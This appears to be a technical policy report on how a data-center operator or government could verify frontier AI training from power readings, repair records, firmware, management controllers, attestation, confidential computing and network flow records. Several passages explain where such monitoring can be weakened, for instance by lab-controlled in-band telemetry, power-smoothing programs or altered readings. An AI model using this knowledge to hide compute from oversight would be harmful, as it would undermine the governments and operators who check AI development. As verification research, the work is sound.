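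It is harder to calculate how much of a cluster is in use from its power draw. Vercellino and colleagues used their measurements to simulate two data centers for a year. Even when every node was busy, the center running training jobs drew only 73% of its rated power, and the center answering user requests drew 80%. An official who saw the 73% figure might wrongly conclude that about a quarter of the cluster was idle.

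The amount of computing per watt also depends on settings such as the power limit. Meta's engineers estimated that lowering a GB200's limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce power by 16.7% and performance by only 5%. They eventually set the limit at 1,020 watts. Someone estimating computation from electricity use would need to know that setting.

### Why a whole cluster's power rises and falls together

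An ordinary data center runs thousands of unrelated programs at once. One server becomes busy as another finishes, so total power draw changes slowly. A large training job puts all its chips through the same phases at the same time. The chips can run close to maximum power during the forward and backward passes, and their power can then fall almost to the idle level while they wait for the gradient exchange over the fabric.

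In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia measured these swings in a large training job on Nvidia H100 systems. They found most of the variation between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, so one rise and fall took between a third of a second and five seconds. The swings grow with the number of chips and can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts at the largest sites.

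Vercellino and colleagues published the power readings from their much smaller jobs. When they trained Stable Diffusion v2, an image generator, on 64 chips across 16 nodes, power varied between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. The widest swings came when the program paused training to test the model by generating images, so gradient exchange isn't the only cause of power swings. When they fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, power climbed for about three minutes as the program loaded. It then fluctuated rapidly, in a pattern consistent with alternating calculation and communication.

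Across a whole site, power use usually looks different when serving a finished model than when training one. Individual nodes still have sudden drops in power, as Vercellino and colleagues found, but the nodes don't have to pause together. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training.

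The swings are dangerous because parts of the power grid have natural rhythms, and a load that changes at the same rhythm can make them oscillate more and more strongly. Choukse and colleagues report rhythms below one cycle per second for long transmission lines and about 1 to 2.5 cycles per second between neighboring generators. The training job they measured overlaps with both ranges. Turbine shafts mostly respond to faster changes, from about seven cycles per second. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida produced swings of about 200 megawatts, which caused oscillations that ended only when its operators took the plant offline. The oscillations caused no serious disruption, but a large training job could produce bigger swings.

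Utilities may therefore limit how fast a data center's power use changes and how much it fluctuates. The building company or operator has to meet these limits, but the lab's training code causes the swings, so neither side can easily solve the problem alone. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* calls for coordination among the cloud provider, the customer, the chip vendor and the utility. Oracle also says that operators often cap the chips' power until they are confident that a job's power use is well behaved. A lab that wants full speed then has a commercial reason to tell its operator when a large job will start and how its power use will vary.

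Meta uses a program called Dimmer to lower the power of chips when the switchboard or panel feeding them nears its limit. Dimmer uses the scheduler's records of job sizes to spare the largest jobs, since slowing one chip would delay all the others in the same job. An outside operator could spare the largest jobs on a lab-managed cluster only if the lab shared its job sizes. The operator would then have a record, collected for electrical safety, of the lab's large jobs.

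### How smoothing weakens the signal

One way to smooth the load is to keep the chips' power up with useless calculations whenever training pauses. Ardestani and colleagues describe a program that does this and can draw nearly 800 watts per chip. On a cluster spanning a whole site, it completely removed the power pulses caused by training and slowed training by less than 3%. Oracle's version detects a pause within a few milliseconds. Such programs run on the same chips as the training job, so the lab has to run them or let the operator do so.

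Newer Nvidia chips can also enforce a minimum power level themselves and limit how quickly their power use rises or falls. The operator can set this feature on the GB200 from outside the operating system. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, setting the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. The feature also wears out; Choukse and colleagues expected it to last a reasonable time relative to a chip's typical five-year life, but Oracle estimates one to two years, depending on use.

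Batteries or other energy storage in the racks waste less energy. They charge while the chips communicate and discharge while the chips calculate. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a system of this kind that requires no changes to the training software, so an operator could install it without the lab's help. Nvidia's GB300 racks combine several of these methods, according to Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*.

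How much an observer can still see depends on the smoothing method. With a battery in the rack, a meter on the hall's switchboard shows an almost flat line, but the chips' own sensors still show the pulses. Smoothing with extra calculations flattens the chips' power readings too, and makes the chips look busier than the training job alone would. Oracle notes that standard measurements can't easily distinguish training activity from the smoothing program's activity. Electricity use also becomes a less reliable measure of useful computing, because some of the power goes into calculations that contribute nothing to the model.

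A flat power profile is no evidence that a lab is hiding a training run, since the utility may have required it. A meter should still show the load rising, staying high for weeks and falling again. Storing enough energy to cover the start and end of a large job would be very expensive, so Choukse and colleagues propose making those changes in load more gradual.

Even without smoothing, an operator's usual logs record readings too infrequently to trace the pulses. Readings taken every three seconds can follow only cycles longer than six seconds, and the cycles that Choukse and colleagues measured lasted five seconds or less. Meta's engineers considered using their power monitoring to trigger the smoothing program, but found the monitoring too slow. Choukse and colleagues propose adding a faster system to monitor the whole site for dangerous power oscillations. If operators install such systems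 to protect the grid, they will also have much better data for recognizing training.

That task remains difficult. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari also found no published study of how often a power-based method would raise false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) has since tested a detector, but on synthetic data.

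### What repairs reveal

When a chip, cable or power supply breaks, a technician replaces it and the operator closes a repair ticket. Contracts such as CoreWeave's with OpenAI require the operator to do this work. A complete set of tickets would show which node failed, when it left service, which part the technician replaced and when the node returned. The tickets and the delivery records together would give a good estimate of how many nodes were available each day.

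*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published by Meta in July 2024, reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Interruptions occurred about once every three hours, or once a day for every 2,100 chips. The Solar Open run in 2025 had one a day for every 1,600 chips, but that figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 17 failures.

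These rates allow a rough check on the number of chips. At Meta's rate, a job on 100,000 chips would have about 47 interruptions a day, compared with eight on 16,384. If an operator declared 16,000 chips but its repair records were closer to the higher figure, an official would have reason to ask about undeclared chips. A low number of repairs would be much weaker evidence, because newer chips may fail less often, many interruptions end with a restart and no new part, and on a lab-managed cluster the operator may hear only about faults that the lab chooses to report.

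Spare-part records can also help track individual chips. Every chip that leaves a server should end up in storage, with the manufacturer or as scrap, and its serial number can be used to check that it did. However, these records contain nothing about the jobs the chips ran.

Failed storage drives are more sensitive because they may contain data the lab stored on them, such as parts of a model or its training data. Meta's racks have one solid-state drive per AI chip, and the nodes that Vercellino and colleagues used have between 3.4 and 14 terabytes of local storage. Even 3.4 terabytes could hold about 170 of the 20-gigabyte checkpoint pieces from the Solar Open run. The lab can protect the data by encrypting the drives or by having the operator destroy them on site. The operator could report that it had replaced and destroyed a drive without reading its contents.

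### Which model, which data and which job

A cluster operator cannot identify a model from power or repair records. Two versions of a model trained with the same program could produce nearly the same power readings even if one was trained on medical papers and the other on computer code. High electricity use could come from one long run or a series of short experiments, and a broken chip looks the same to the technician in either case.

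The records also can't establish whether two busy halls are working on one job. Each hall might be training its own model, or one might be training while the other serves users. Simultaneous drops in power use would suggest a shared job, because a failure in one hall stops a shared job in both. But a fault in the grid connection or the cooling system could cause the same pattern, as could a lab pausing two separate jobs for maintenance.

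An operator could look for stronger evidence that two halls are sharing a job by lowering the power limit in one of them. Ardestani and colleagues found that slowing a single server also reduces the power drawn by the other servers on the same job. If the second hall's consumption fell too, the halls would probably be sharing a job. But the test would slow the customer's training run, which a contract like CoreWeave's with OpenAI might well forbid.

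## Firmware, management controllers and the limits of reading a lab's servers

Besides the processors that run the lab's software, every AI server contains several small computers that start the machine, monitor its temperature and control its power. Each has its own firmware. The operator normally manages these small computers even on a lab-managed cluster, so it can take some measurements inside the lab's servers without using the operating system.

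### Who writes, signs and installs the firmware

Firmware makers sign their packages so that a device can check who made a package and whether anyone has altered it. Nvidia's (2025) update guide for the DGX GB200, a complete rack of servers and switches, lists separate packages for the servers, the switches and the power supplies. The table shows who is responsible for the main parts.

| Component | Who supplies the firmware | Who vouches for it | Who installs it |
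|---|---|---|---|
| Motherboard | Nvidia, on its own DGX servers | Nvidia | Operator, through the management controller |
| Management controller | Nvidia on DGX servers, Dell on Dell servers | Nvidia on DGX servers | Operator, over a separate management network |
| AI chip | Nvidia | Nvidia | Operator, but on the GB200 the node's operating system must be running |
| Network card | Nvidia | Nvidia, which publishes values for checking it | Usually the operator |
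| Switch between AI chips | Nvidia | Nvidia | Operator, through the switch's own controller or operating system |

Other suppliers also provide parts with firmware. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* covers power supplies from Delta and LiteOn and data-path chips from Broadcom and Astera Labs. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* describes how the operator of a Dell server updates firmware on the board that carries Nvidia's chips through Dell's management controller.

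Nvidia also has some control over which operating systems can start on its servers. A feature called Secure Boot blocks any operating system that lacks an approved signature. According to Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, Nvidia uses its own key to sign the Microsoft key on the list of approved keys.

Updating a GB200 node's firmware interrupts its work. The administrator checks the installed versions, does a trial run and sends the first package to the management controller, which took 13 minutes in Nvidia's example. The new firmware takes effect only after the node loses power completely. The administrator then repeats the procedure with a second package, for the processors and AI chips. A lab in the middle of a large training run would have to replace the node with a spare or stop the job.

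### What the management controller can do

The management controller has its own processor and network connection, so it works even when the server's operating system is off. Operators use Nvidia's Infra Controller program to manage bare-metal servers through these controllers. According to Nvidia's *BMC and Out of Band Setup*, a controller must let the operator switch the server on and off, choose what it starts from, turn Secure Boot on or off, and list and update the firmware.

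The controllers also give the operator an inventory that doesn't depend on the lab. When a rack arrives, Infra Controller finds every processor, AI chip, network card and drive and compares them with the expected list, according to Nvidia's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle*. Nvidia has since added an alert for missing AI chips. An operator with such a system could report how many chips a cluster has without relying on delivery records alone.

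The operator knows much less about the software. Infra Controller installs the operating system that the customer chooses, but does not manage it once the server starts to boot. It doesn't directly detect whether the operating system failed to start, according to Nvidia's *FAQs*. Oracle's *Security Overview* similarly says that on a single-tenant bare-metal server with no Oracle software, the customer is responsible for the operating system and everything above it.

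Bare metal also creates a risk for the operator, because a customer with full access to a server could change its firmware. Infra Controller therefore locks the motherboard's settings while a customer has the server, and blocks the connection between the server's operating system and its management controller. According to Nvidia's *Key Capabilities*, it treats every server as untrustworthy and never bases security decisions on what the server's own software reports. But if an operator puts the controllers on the same network as the customers' operating systems, the operator has to build its own barriers between them.

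### Cleaning a server between customers

A customer could leave malicious firmware on a server for the next customer. Oracle's *First principles baking security into the cloud* gives this as the reason for a hardware "root of trust", a protected component that other parts of the system can rely on. The only task of Oracle's version is to wipe the firmware and install a known good copy. Oracle's *Secure Compute* states that the company does this for every new server and between customers, whatever type of server they rent.

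Infra Controller follows a longer procedure when a customer gives up a server. It erases the drives, the ordinary memory and the AI chips' memory, resets the network cards and checks the firmware again. It also removes the customer's network settings and doesn't report the server as released until the network card confirms that it has left all of that customer's networks.

Servers on a dedicated cluster seldom move between customers, so cleaning matters mainly when a server first arrives, when the lab returns one for repair and when the contract ends. An official who examined a server after the cleaning at the end of the contract would find none of the lab's files on it. The operator could still supply the inventory, the firmware versions and the date of the cleaning.

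### How a reading leaves the chip

An in-band reading, one taken by software on the node's operating system, passes through these steps:

1. Sensors and counters on the AI chip record its power, temperature and activity.
2. Nvidia's driver, the program through which the operating system uses the chip, reads the values.
3. The Nvidia Management Library (NVML) gives them to a monitoring program on the same node.
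4. The monitoring program sends them over the network to a database.

On a lab-managed cluster, the lab controls every step after the first. For example, Nvidia's *Observability Stack Configuration* instructs the administrator to turn on the monitoring program in the software image, the master copy of the software that every node receives. If the lab maintains that image, the operator gets in-band readings only when the lab includes the program and sends the results, which the lab could also alter.

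An out-of-band reading avoids the lab's software:

1. The same kinds of sensors and counters record the values.
2. The management controller collects them over connections inside the server.
3. The controller makes them available through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers.
4. The operator's software retrieves them over the management network.

The out-of-band route on the DGX GB200 carries far more than power and temperature, according to Nvidia's manual for Mission Control, its cluster-management software. For each AI chip, the Redfish readings include energy used, the share of memory in use, traffic over the fast links between chips, and the activity of the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. There are separate activity figures for several number formats.

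| Route | Typical readings | Interval | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-band, basic NVML readings | Chip and memory use, power, temperature, clock speeds, traffic to and from the chip | 1 second in Rahman and Tajdari's tests | Whoever runs the operating system |
| In-band, detailed activity figures | How busy the chip's processing units are | 10 seconds by default in Omnia, a cluster-management toolkit | Whoever runs the operating system |
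| Out-of-band, management controller | Power, energy, memory use, tensor-core activity, link traffic, errors, firmware versions | Depends on the controller and the operator's software | Operator |
| Out-of-band, power shelf | Current, voltage, power and energy for the rack's power supplies | Depends on the shelf and the operator's software | Operator |

The in-band intervals come from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) and Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*. NVML has provided the detailed activity figures since Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026).

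An operator of a lab-managed cluster may therefore be able to see how hard individual chips are working, which a power meter can't show. But Nvidia warns that the available readings vary with the hardware and especially the firmware, so another company's GB200 servers may offer fewer. The list also doesn't specify how often each reading is updated. If the controllers update slowly, the operator may see that a chip was busy all afternoon but not be able to follow individual training steps.

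Even if CoreWeave can collect the figures, the limit on statistics in its contract with OpenAI may not allow it, because a record of tensor-core activity describes OpenAI's work more than CoreWeave's service.

### Whether the readings can be trusted

Rahman and Tajdari use NVML readings to tell training from other work, and they set three conditions for relying on such readings when someone has a reason to cheat. The monitor must read the values from a source that the monitored company can't tamper with. It must sign them so that nobody can replace them in transit or resend old ones. The monitoring program must also be the approved version. Without the first condition, anyone with enough control over the software could return false values.

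In-band readings on a lab-managed cluster don't meet these conditions unless there is some outside check on the lab's software. Out-of-band readings are better protected against the lab, but a government would also have to trust the operator, which could edit its database. Nvidia also didn't design the counters to serve as evidence. Ansari points out that they are meant for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces, and rates reusing them as the weakest of three designs for measuring computation on the chip.

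The lab can also mislead an honest sensor, because power-smoothing programs raise the activity figures too.

### What attestation proves

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which firmware or software it is running. It begins with a root of trust in the device. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the one in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, a small security processor that starts from code fixed permanently in the chip, before any other firmware may run.

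The root of trust computes a hash of the firmware, which is a short number that changes if anyone changes the firmware. Engineers call this hash a measurement. The party that wants to check the device, the verifier, sends it a random number. The device signs the measurement and the random number together, with a secret key that never leaves it:

m = H(firmware)

evidence = m, Sign(m, n)

Here H is the hash function, n is the random number and Sign is the signature made with the device's key. Because n is new each time, the device can't reuse an old answer. The verifier checks the signature and compares m with the value for the approved firmware.

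Nvidia supplies most of what the verifier needs. It issues the certificates that show a key belongs to a genuine device, and it does not support certificates from anyone else for the external roots of trust that guard parts such as management controllers (Nvidia, 2026). IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* describes a public service that Nvidia runs to provide reference values for its AI chips, network cards and switches. A government that relied on this system would have to trust Nvidia as well as the operator.

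Attestation could make out-of-band readings more credible in reports. An operator could show that a cluster's management controllers run Nvidia's firmware and not a version altered to report low figures. But a matching measurement establishes only which firmware is present, not how long the chip worked or which model it trained.

The AI chip's attestation also leaves out the driver, according to a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* It covers the chip's firmware, including the firmware that the driver loads onto the chip. To check the driver, a verifier needs separate evidence from the server's main processor. Some operators may not use attestation at all, since Infra Controller leaves it off by default.

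### What the operator can still see under confidential computing

Confidential computing uses the hardware to hide code and data from whoever runs the machine. Nvidia's reference architecture, a design it recommends to other companies, applies this to inference on a customer's premises. The aim is to let the customer run a lab's model without getting a copy of its parameters, or weights.

The lab's software runs in a protected virtual machine, the guest. The operator runs the host, which is the physical server and the software underneath the guest. The main processor protects the guest's memory, and the AI chip protects its own memory and its connection to the guest. The lab delivers the model weights encrypted. The guest sends attestation evidence to a key service, which releases the decryption key only if the evidence matches the lab's policy. The weights become readable only inside the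 guest and the AI chip.

Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* divides the operating information between host and guest.

| Where the information arises | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Host | Use of the main processor, memory, drives and network cards; health and firmware of the AI chips; whether the guest started |
| Guest | Speed and volume of the service, use of the AI chips, errors in the lab's program |
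| Attestation and key logs | Which guest image ran, when it received a key or why the service refused |
| Hidden from the operator | Weights, keys, user requests, answers and decrypted data |

The lab decides which of the guest's figures leave the guest, and the operator can choose whether to collect those. The operator can't bypass the lab's decision by running NVML on the host, because NVML needs the Nvidia driver, and Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* puts that driver only inside the guest.

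The operator can still switch off the server's power, block its network or refuse to start the guest, according to Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*. In an emergency the operator can restart or replace the guest, but this gives it no keys and no way to look inside. Nvidia excludes physical attacks and side channels (indirect clues such as power use) from the protection. Both exclusions matter when the operator has the machine in its own building.

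In Nvidia's design, the operator's software runs underneath the lab's, unlike in the bare-metal clusters described so far. A lab that adopted this design for a training cluster would give the operator back control of part of a layer the lab now controls, and in exchange the hardware would protect everything above that layer.

### Protecting the weights and reporting on the lab

Labs and governments have good reason to protect model weights, since anyone who steals them has the model. But the protection that stops an operator's employee from copying the weights also removes some of the measurements the operator could otherwise report.

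AI chip utilization is the clearest example, because under Nvidia's design that figure comes from the guest. Nvidia also describes a development mode for the H100 that turns performance counters on and security protections off, which implies that the counters are off in the fully protected mode. If management controllers still passed on tensor-core activity in the fully protected mode, the operator would lose less information. Either way, the operator can still see the number of nodes, the repair tickets and the electricity use.

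The best reply is that a lab could use attestation to prove a few chosen facts while hiding everything else. Suppose the lab and a government agreed on a small program that adds up how much computing each chip does. An auditor would review its code and publish its hash. The program would run inside the protected guest, next to the training code, and sign its totals with a key tied to the attestation. An official could then confirm that the approved program had produced the figure, without seeing the model or the data. Nvidia's design already relies on a similar agreement on approved software and logging rules, so neither party needs unlimited access to the other's code.

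Adding such a program wouldn't be simple, though, because the program would have to read its values through a driver that the lab can't alter.

The verifier would therefore have to check the guest's whole software image, and the lab would need new approval whenever it changed that image. The training code could stay outside the check, so engineers would not need approval for their frequent changes to it.

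It is harder to confirm that the lab's signed figures cover every chip. A signed total from 10,000 chips is no evidence about another 10,000 that never ran the program. An official would rely on the lab's figures for detail, but could check for missing machines by comparing the number of reporting chips with the operator's inventory and electricity records.

Companies already sell some parts of such a system, such as attestation for firmware and protected guests, but Ansari lists tamper-resistant on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop this metering, and that it would take another four years to become widespread enough.

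The public examples of confidential computing at AI companies mostly concern finished models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* covers protecting the model and users' data during inference. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* mentions Apple's use of Nvidia chips for inference, and a project in which Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI protect model weights on customers' premises. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection to a whole rack, which would suit training better because a large job must constantly move data between chips. None of these examples involves a frontier training run, but a lab might well protect one without announcing it.

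### When the operator needs consent to install firmware

An operator with the passwords to every management controller and a signed update from Nvidia controls the firmware, even if it has promised not to install the update without the lab's consent.

In practice, the operator's management software can help enforce the requirement for the lab's consent. Infra Controller normally updates firmware only on servers that no customer is using, and a dedicated cluster may have few of those. Updating a server in use requires a restart with a setting that expressly accepts the update. The operator could probably override the software, but it would have trouble doing so secretly, because the node would drop out of its job and the lab could check the firmware version afterward.

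Confidential computing would enforce the consent requirement technically. If the operator changes a component that attestation measures, the key service stops releasing the lab's keys until someone reviews and approves the new measurement. The operator could still install the update, but the lab's protected software would not run on that server until then.

The operator also has little influence over what the firmware does. On Nvidia's own systems, it can choose which version to install and when, but it can't write a new measuring function and sign it with Nvidia's key. A government that wanted the firmware to record something new would need Nvidia to write and sign the update, the operator to install it and the lab to accept the interruption, so a law that bound only the operator would not be enough.

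## The network fabric and what its traffic reveals

Network records, unlike power and repair records, can often show whether two busy halls are running the same job. Chips that train a model together must exchange data, and the switches between them can log which chips did so.

### Five networks in one cluster

Alibaba Cloud's training servers each have eight GPUs and nine network cards, according to *Evolution of Aegis* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2025). Eight of the cards connect to the fabric, also called the back-end network, and the ninth connects to a front-end network for all other traffic. *FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes back-end networks as dedicated to traffic between GPUs.

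A cluster has up to five networks, though storage and outside traffic may share equipment. The table shows a typical division of work on a lab-managed cluster, but contracts can change it.

| Network | What it carries | Who configures it | Who can monitor it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links inside a server or rack | Exchanges between neighboring chips | Operator installs it, lab's software uses it | Lab in detail, operator perhaps as totals from the management controllers |
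| Fabric | Exchanges between chips in different servers or racks | Operator, sometimes with the lab | Operator at the switches, lab on the nodes |
| Storage | Training data and checkpoints | Operator or a storage company | Operator or storage company, and lab |
| Management | Commands to the management controllers and readings from them | Operator | Operator |
| Outside connection | User requests, downloads and engineers' logins | Operator up to the cluster's edge, lab behind it | Both |

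The storage network carries modest traffic, but that traffic can reveal a model's approximate size. Solar Open's checkpoints, for example, took up roughly 12 bytes for each of the model's 102 billion parameters. Someone who knew that ratio could estimate a model's parameter count from the volume of each save. The ratio depends on the optimizer and on what the lab chooses to save, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

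### When the lab designs the fabric

In a conventional data center, the switches choose a route for each stream of data and find a new one when a cable fails. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a set of network rules that OpenAI developed with Microsoft and several chip companies to handle routing differently for its largest training jobs.

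With MRC, the network card in each node divides a transfer into packets, spreads them over more than a hundred routes, and writes each packet's full route into its address. The switches only follow a table that normally doesn't change after installation. If a packet is lost, the card stops using that route within tens of microseconds and resends the packet on another.

Each card also connects to several parallel networks, or planes. For example, an 800-gigabit card can split its capacity into eight 100-gigabit-per-second links. This lets engineers connect about 131,000 GPUs with two layers of switches instead of the three or four that a conventional design would need.

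MRC runs at Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). Oracle's *Introduction* to its network design states that Oracle normally supplies the central control software and the software on the cards, but lets unnamed "key customers" design their own. OpenAI helped design MRC, so it probably has more influence over the fabric at Abilene than an ordinary cloud customer would.

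The change moves some of the best evidence for monitoring from the switches to the nodes. Araujo and colleagues describe Clustermapper, a program with an agent on every node. Together the agents test every link in the network once a millisecond, even when no job is running. These readings are in-band, so on a lab-managed cluster the operator would need the lab to share them.

The switches still keep their own records, including how many times a link drops out, but these records can be wrong. During a training job on 75,000 GPUs, one switch stopped forwarding packets while appearing to work. Clustermapper measured the lost packets, and an automatic system restarted the switch.

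OpenAI writes that "we" had to restart four switches while a recent model was training, and that this required no coordination with the teams running the jobs. The "we" suggests that OpenAI's engineers help run the switches on at least some clusters, which would be an exception to the usual rule that the cloud company controls the network.

MRC also makes it harder for an outside observer to use link failures to work out which machines are running the same job. On older networks, a broken link could crash a job, so an official could match link failures with restarts. With MRC, links between the two layers of switches can fail several times a minute with no measurable effect on training. Faults closer to a node can still slow a job. When a faulty part on one switch repeatedly cut one link to each of three nodes in a 50,000-GPU job, the whole job ran about 25% slower for a minute. Traffic should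 then have slowed at every port in the job, including ports far from the fault.

### What the network equipment can record

An operator can collect four kinds of information about a fabric without reading any messages:

- The topology is the map of which card connects to which switch. The operator needs it for installation and repairs.
- Port counters give the number of bytes that enter and leave each port. Operators often read them every second or every few minutes.
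- Error records cover lost or damaged packets, broken links, repeated transmissions and signs of congestion.
- Flow records describe individual transfers. A typical record contains the start time, the sending and receiving addresses, the switches along the way, the size and the duration.

Flow records are the most revealing because they show which chips exchange data, but they also take the most effort to collect. One common method is mirroring, in which a switch copies the relevant part of each packet to a separate server. Oracle advertises that its cloud network cards support flow logs, virtual test access points that copy traffic for inspection, and a tool for analyzing network paths.

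Spreading packets over many routes makes mirroring harder because each switch handles only a fraction of any transfer. But each packet still contains the receiving card's address, so an operator could combine records from several switches. Port counters become easier to use because MRC normally divides traffic equally among the planes. An operator with counters from only one of eight planes could multiply by eight to estimate a node's total.

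Faults are also easier to spot when traffic is spread evenly. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), based on two years of use, recommends comparing the ports on a switch that should carry equal loads. Any port that differs probably has a hardware fault or a wrong setting, or is carrying unrelated traffic.

The messages sent during training contain mostly gradients, intermediate results and sometimes the model's parameters. An operator that copied complete packets would be copying pieces of the model, and CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI forbids it to intercept customer data. Flow records contain no such data, but they describe how the lab trains, so the contract's narrow clause on statistics may exclude them too.

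### Why training traffic is regular

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, and one copy of it would learn too slowly. Engineers therefore divide the work in several ways at once, and each leaves its own mark on the network:

- In data parallelism, many copies of the model exchange gradients before each update. The transfers are large and come at the end of a step.
- In pipeline parallelism, successive groups of layers are on different chips, which pass intermediate results along the line. The transfers are smaller, come throughout the step and all have the same size.
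- In tensor parallelism, several chips share each calculation. They exchange so much data that engineers usually keep them in the same server or rack, where the fabric's switches can't see the traffic.

Chips usually stay in these groups for the whole job, so each chip keeps communicating with the same few partners. In a 512-GPU example from *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), each GPU had 64 plausible partners on the network but exchanged data with only nine.

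The timing is also mostly regular, since every step involves the same amount of work. Liu and colleagues show network cards that are nearly idle for most of a step and then send a burst of data, with a typical step lasting about 30 seconds. But in *Holmes*, Yao, Hu and colleagues measured training on tens of thousands of GPUs and found that some steps took more than twice the normal time. An observer should therefore look at the typical gap between bursts over many steps.

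### A worked example

Suppose a lab trains a model with 100 billion parameters and stores each gradient value in two bytes. One full set of gradients then takes 200 gigabytes (GB). If the lab splits each copy of the model evenly across 64 chips, each chip holds 3.125 GB of gradients.

Each chip has to average its share with the chips that hold the same share in the other copies. A common method is the ring exchange. With N copies, the matching chips form a ring of N, and each divides its 3.125 GB into N pieces. In the first half of the exchange, every chip repeatedly sends a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After N − 1 rounds, each chip has the complete sum for one piece. In the second half, another N − 1 rounds distribute the finished pieces to everyone. So the amount each chip sends is

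2 × (N − 1)/N × 3.125 GB

With eight copies this is 5.47 GB, with 100 copies it is 6.19 GB, and as the number of copies grows it approaches 6.25 GB. A 400-gigabit-per-second link carries 50 GB a second, so it sends 6.25 GB in about 0.125 seconds.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The model uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of them, and their chips exchange additional data during the step.
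- The chips exchange gradients once per step, without compressing them. Four-byte values would double the traffic to 12.5 GB.
- The chips do all the adding themselves. Some switches can do part of it, which reduces the traffic.
- Each chip has a link of its own and can use its full speed. In a small test by Araujo and colleagues, a ring exchange over a conventional network with one connection per transfer reached only about half the possible speed, which would stretch the burst to 0.25 seconds.
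- The exchange takes place after the calculation. In practice, engineers try to do both at once, which makes the burst longer and lower.

If an observer sees these bursts every ten seconds, each step probably takes ten seconds, which makes 8,640 steps a day. How clearly the bursts appear depends on how often the operator reads the counters. A one-second reading that includes a whole burst would average 50 gigabits a second, an eighth of the true peak. A five-minute reading would average 5 gigabits a second, and the separate steps would not be visible.

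The observer has to estimate the job's size by counting the chips that share the rhythm or exchange data with one another. With 100 copies, there would be 6,400 chips. Traffic per chip doesn't indicate the job's size, because each chip sends almost the same amount whether there are 100 copies or 1,000.

The volume also doesn't determine the size of the model. A model with 50 billion parameters would produce exactly the same bursts with 32 chips per copy, or with 64 chips per copy and four-byte gradients. An observer who could work out from the flow records how many chips hold one copy could estimate the size much better, but would still have to guess the number format.

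### How operators reconstruct customers' jobs

Cloud companies usually don't know how their customers' programs communicate, and the customers don't know how the network is laid out (Canini, Benson and colleagues, *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads*, 2025). This makes it hard to tell why a job has slowed down. Engineers at two Chinese cloud companies have therefore built tools that infer some of the missing information, and their results are the best public evidence of what an operator could learn.

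Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, come closest to what a government might want. Their system runs on a training platform with which Huawei Cloud serves internal users and partner companies. It uses only flow records from mirrored packets and the map of the cluster, and works in four steps:

1. It puts any two GPUs that exchange data into the same group. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, because traffic inside a server is invisible to the switches.
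2. It looks at the gaps between transfers. Gaps within a step are short and gaps between steps are long, so a statistical test can find the boundaries.
3. It classifies each pair of GPUs. If the transfers within a step all have one size, the pair belongs to a pipeline. If the sizes vary, the pair is exchanging gradients. A further check corrects pairs that don't fit with their neighbors.
4. It takes the end of each gradient exchange as the end of a step, and draws a timeline for every GPU.

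The system found 19 training jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs from one minute of records, and the users confirmed the result. It classified every pair correctly in five other jobs with 1,024 GPUs each. Without the final check, it classified 96% of pairs correctly from one minute of data. For one 1,024-GPU job, the timeline's error was at most 0.3% compared with measurements from inside the training program.

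These figures come from cooperative internal users running known kinds of training, because the researchers had no access to other customers' settings. The system only had to sort out jobs that were already training language models, so the test didn't measure whether it could tell training from other work or cope with a lab trying to disguise its traffic.

SkeletonHunter, which Liu and colleagues built at Alibaba Cloud, needs less detailed data. It uses each network card's throughput, measured once a second, to find cards whose traffic bursts have the same rhythm. These cards probably hold the same part of the model in different copies. From these matches and the number of GPUs in the job, which Alibaba knows from the customer's order, it infers how the customer has divided the model. It then sends test messages only along the routes the job probably uses. For 2,048 cards, this reduces the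 tests per round from about 60,000 to 2,600.

The system covers more than 40,000 GPUs and about 2,000 jobs at a time. Over six months it found 4,816 network failures. Its alarms were correct 98.2% of the time, and it caught 99.3% of the failures that Alibaba knew about, partly from customers' complaints. It traced failures to the right component in 95.7% of cases. These three figures measure how well it finds faults, so they support its picture of customers' jobs only indirectly. Liu and colleagues warn that debugging sessions or new ways of dividing a model can make that picture wrong.

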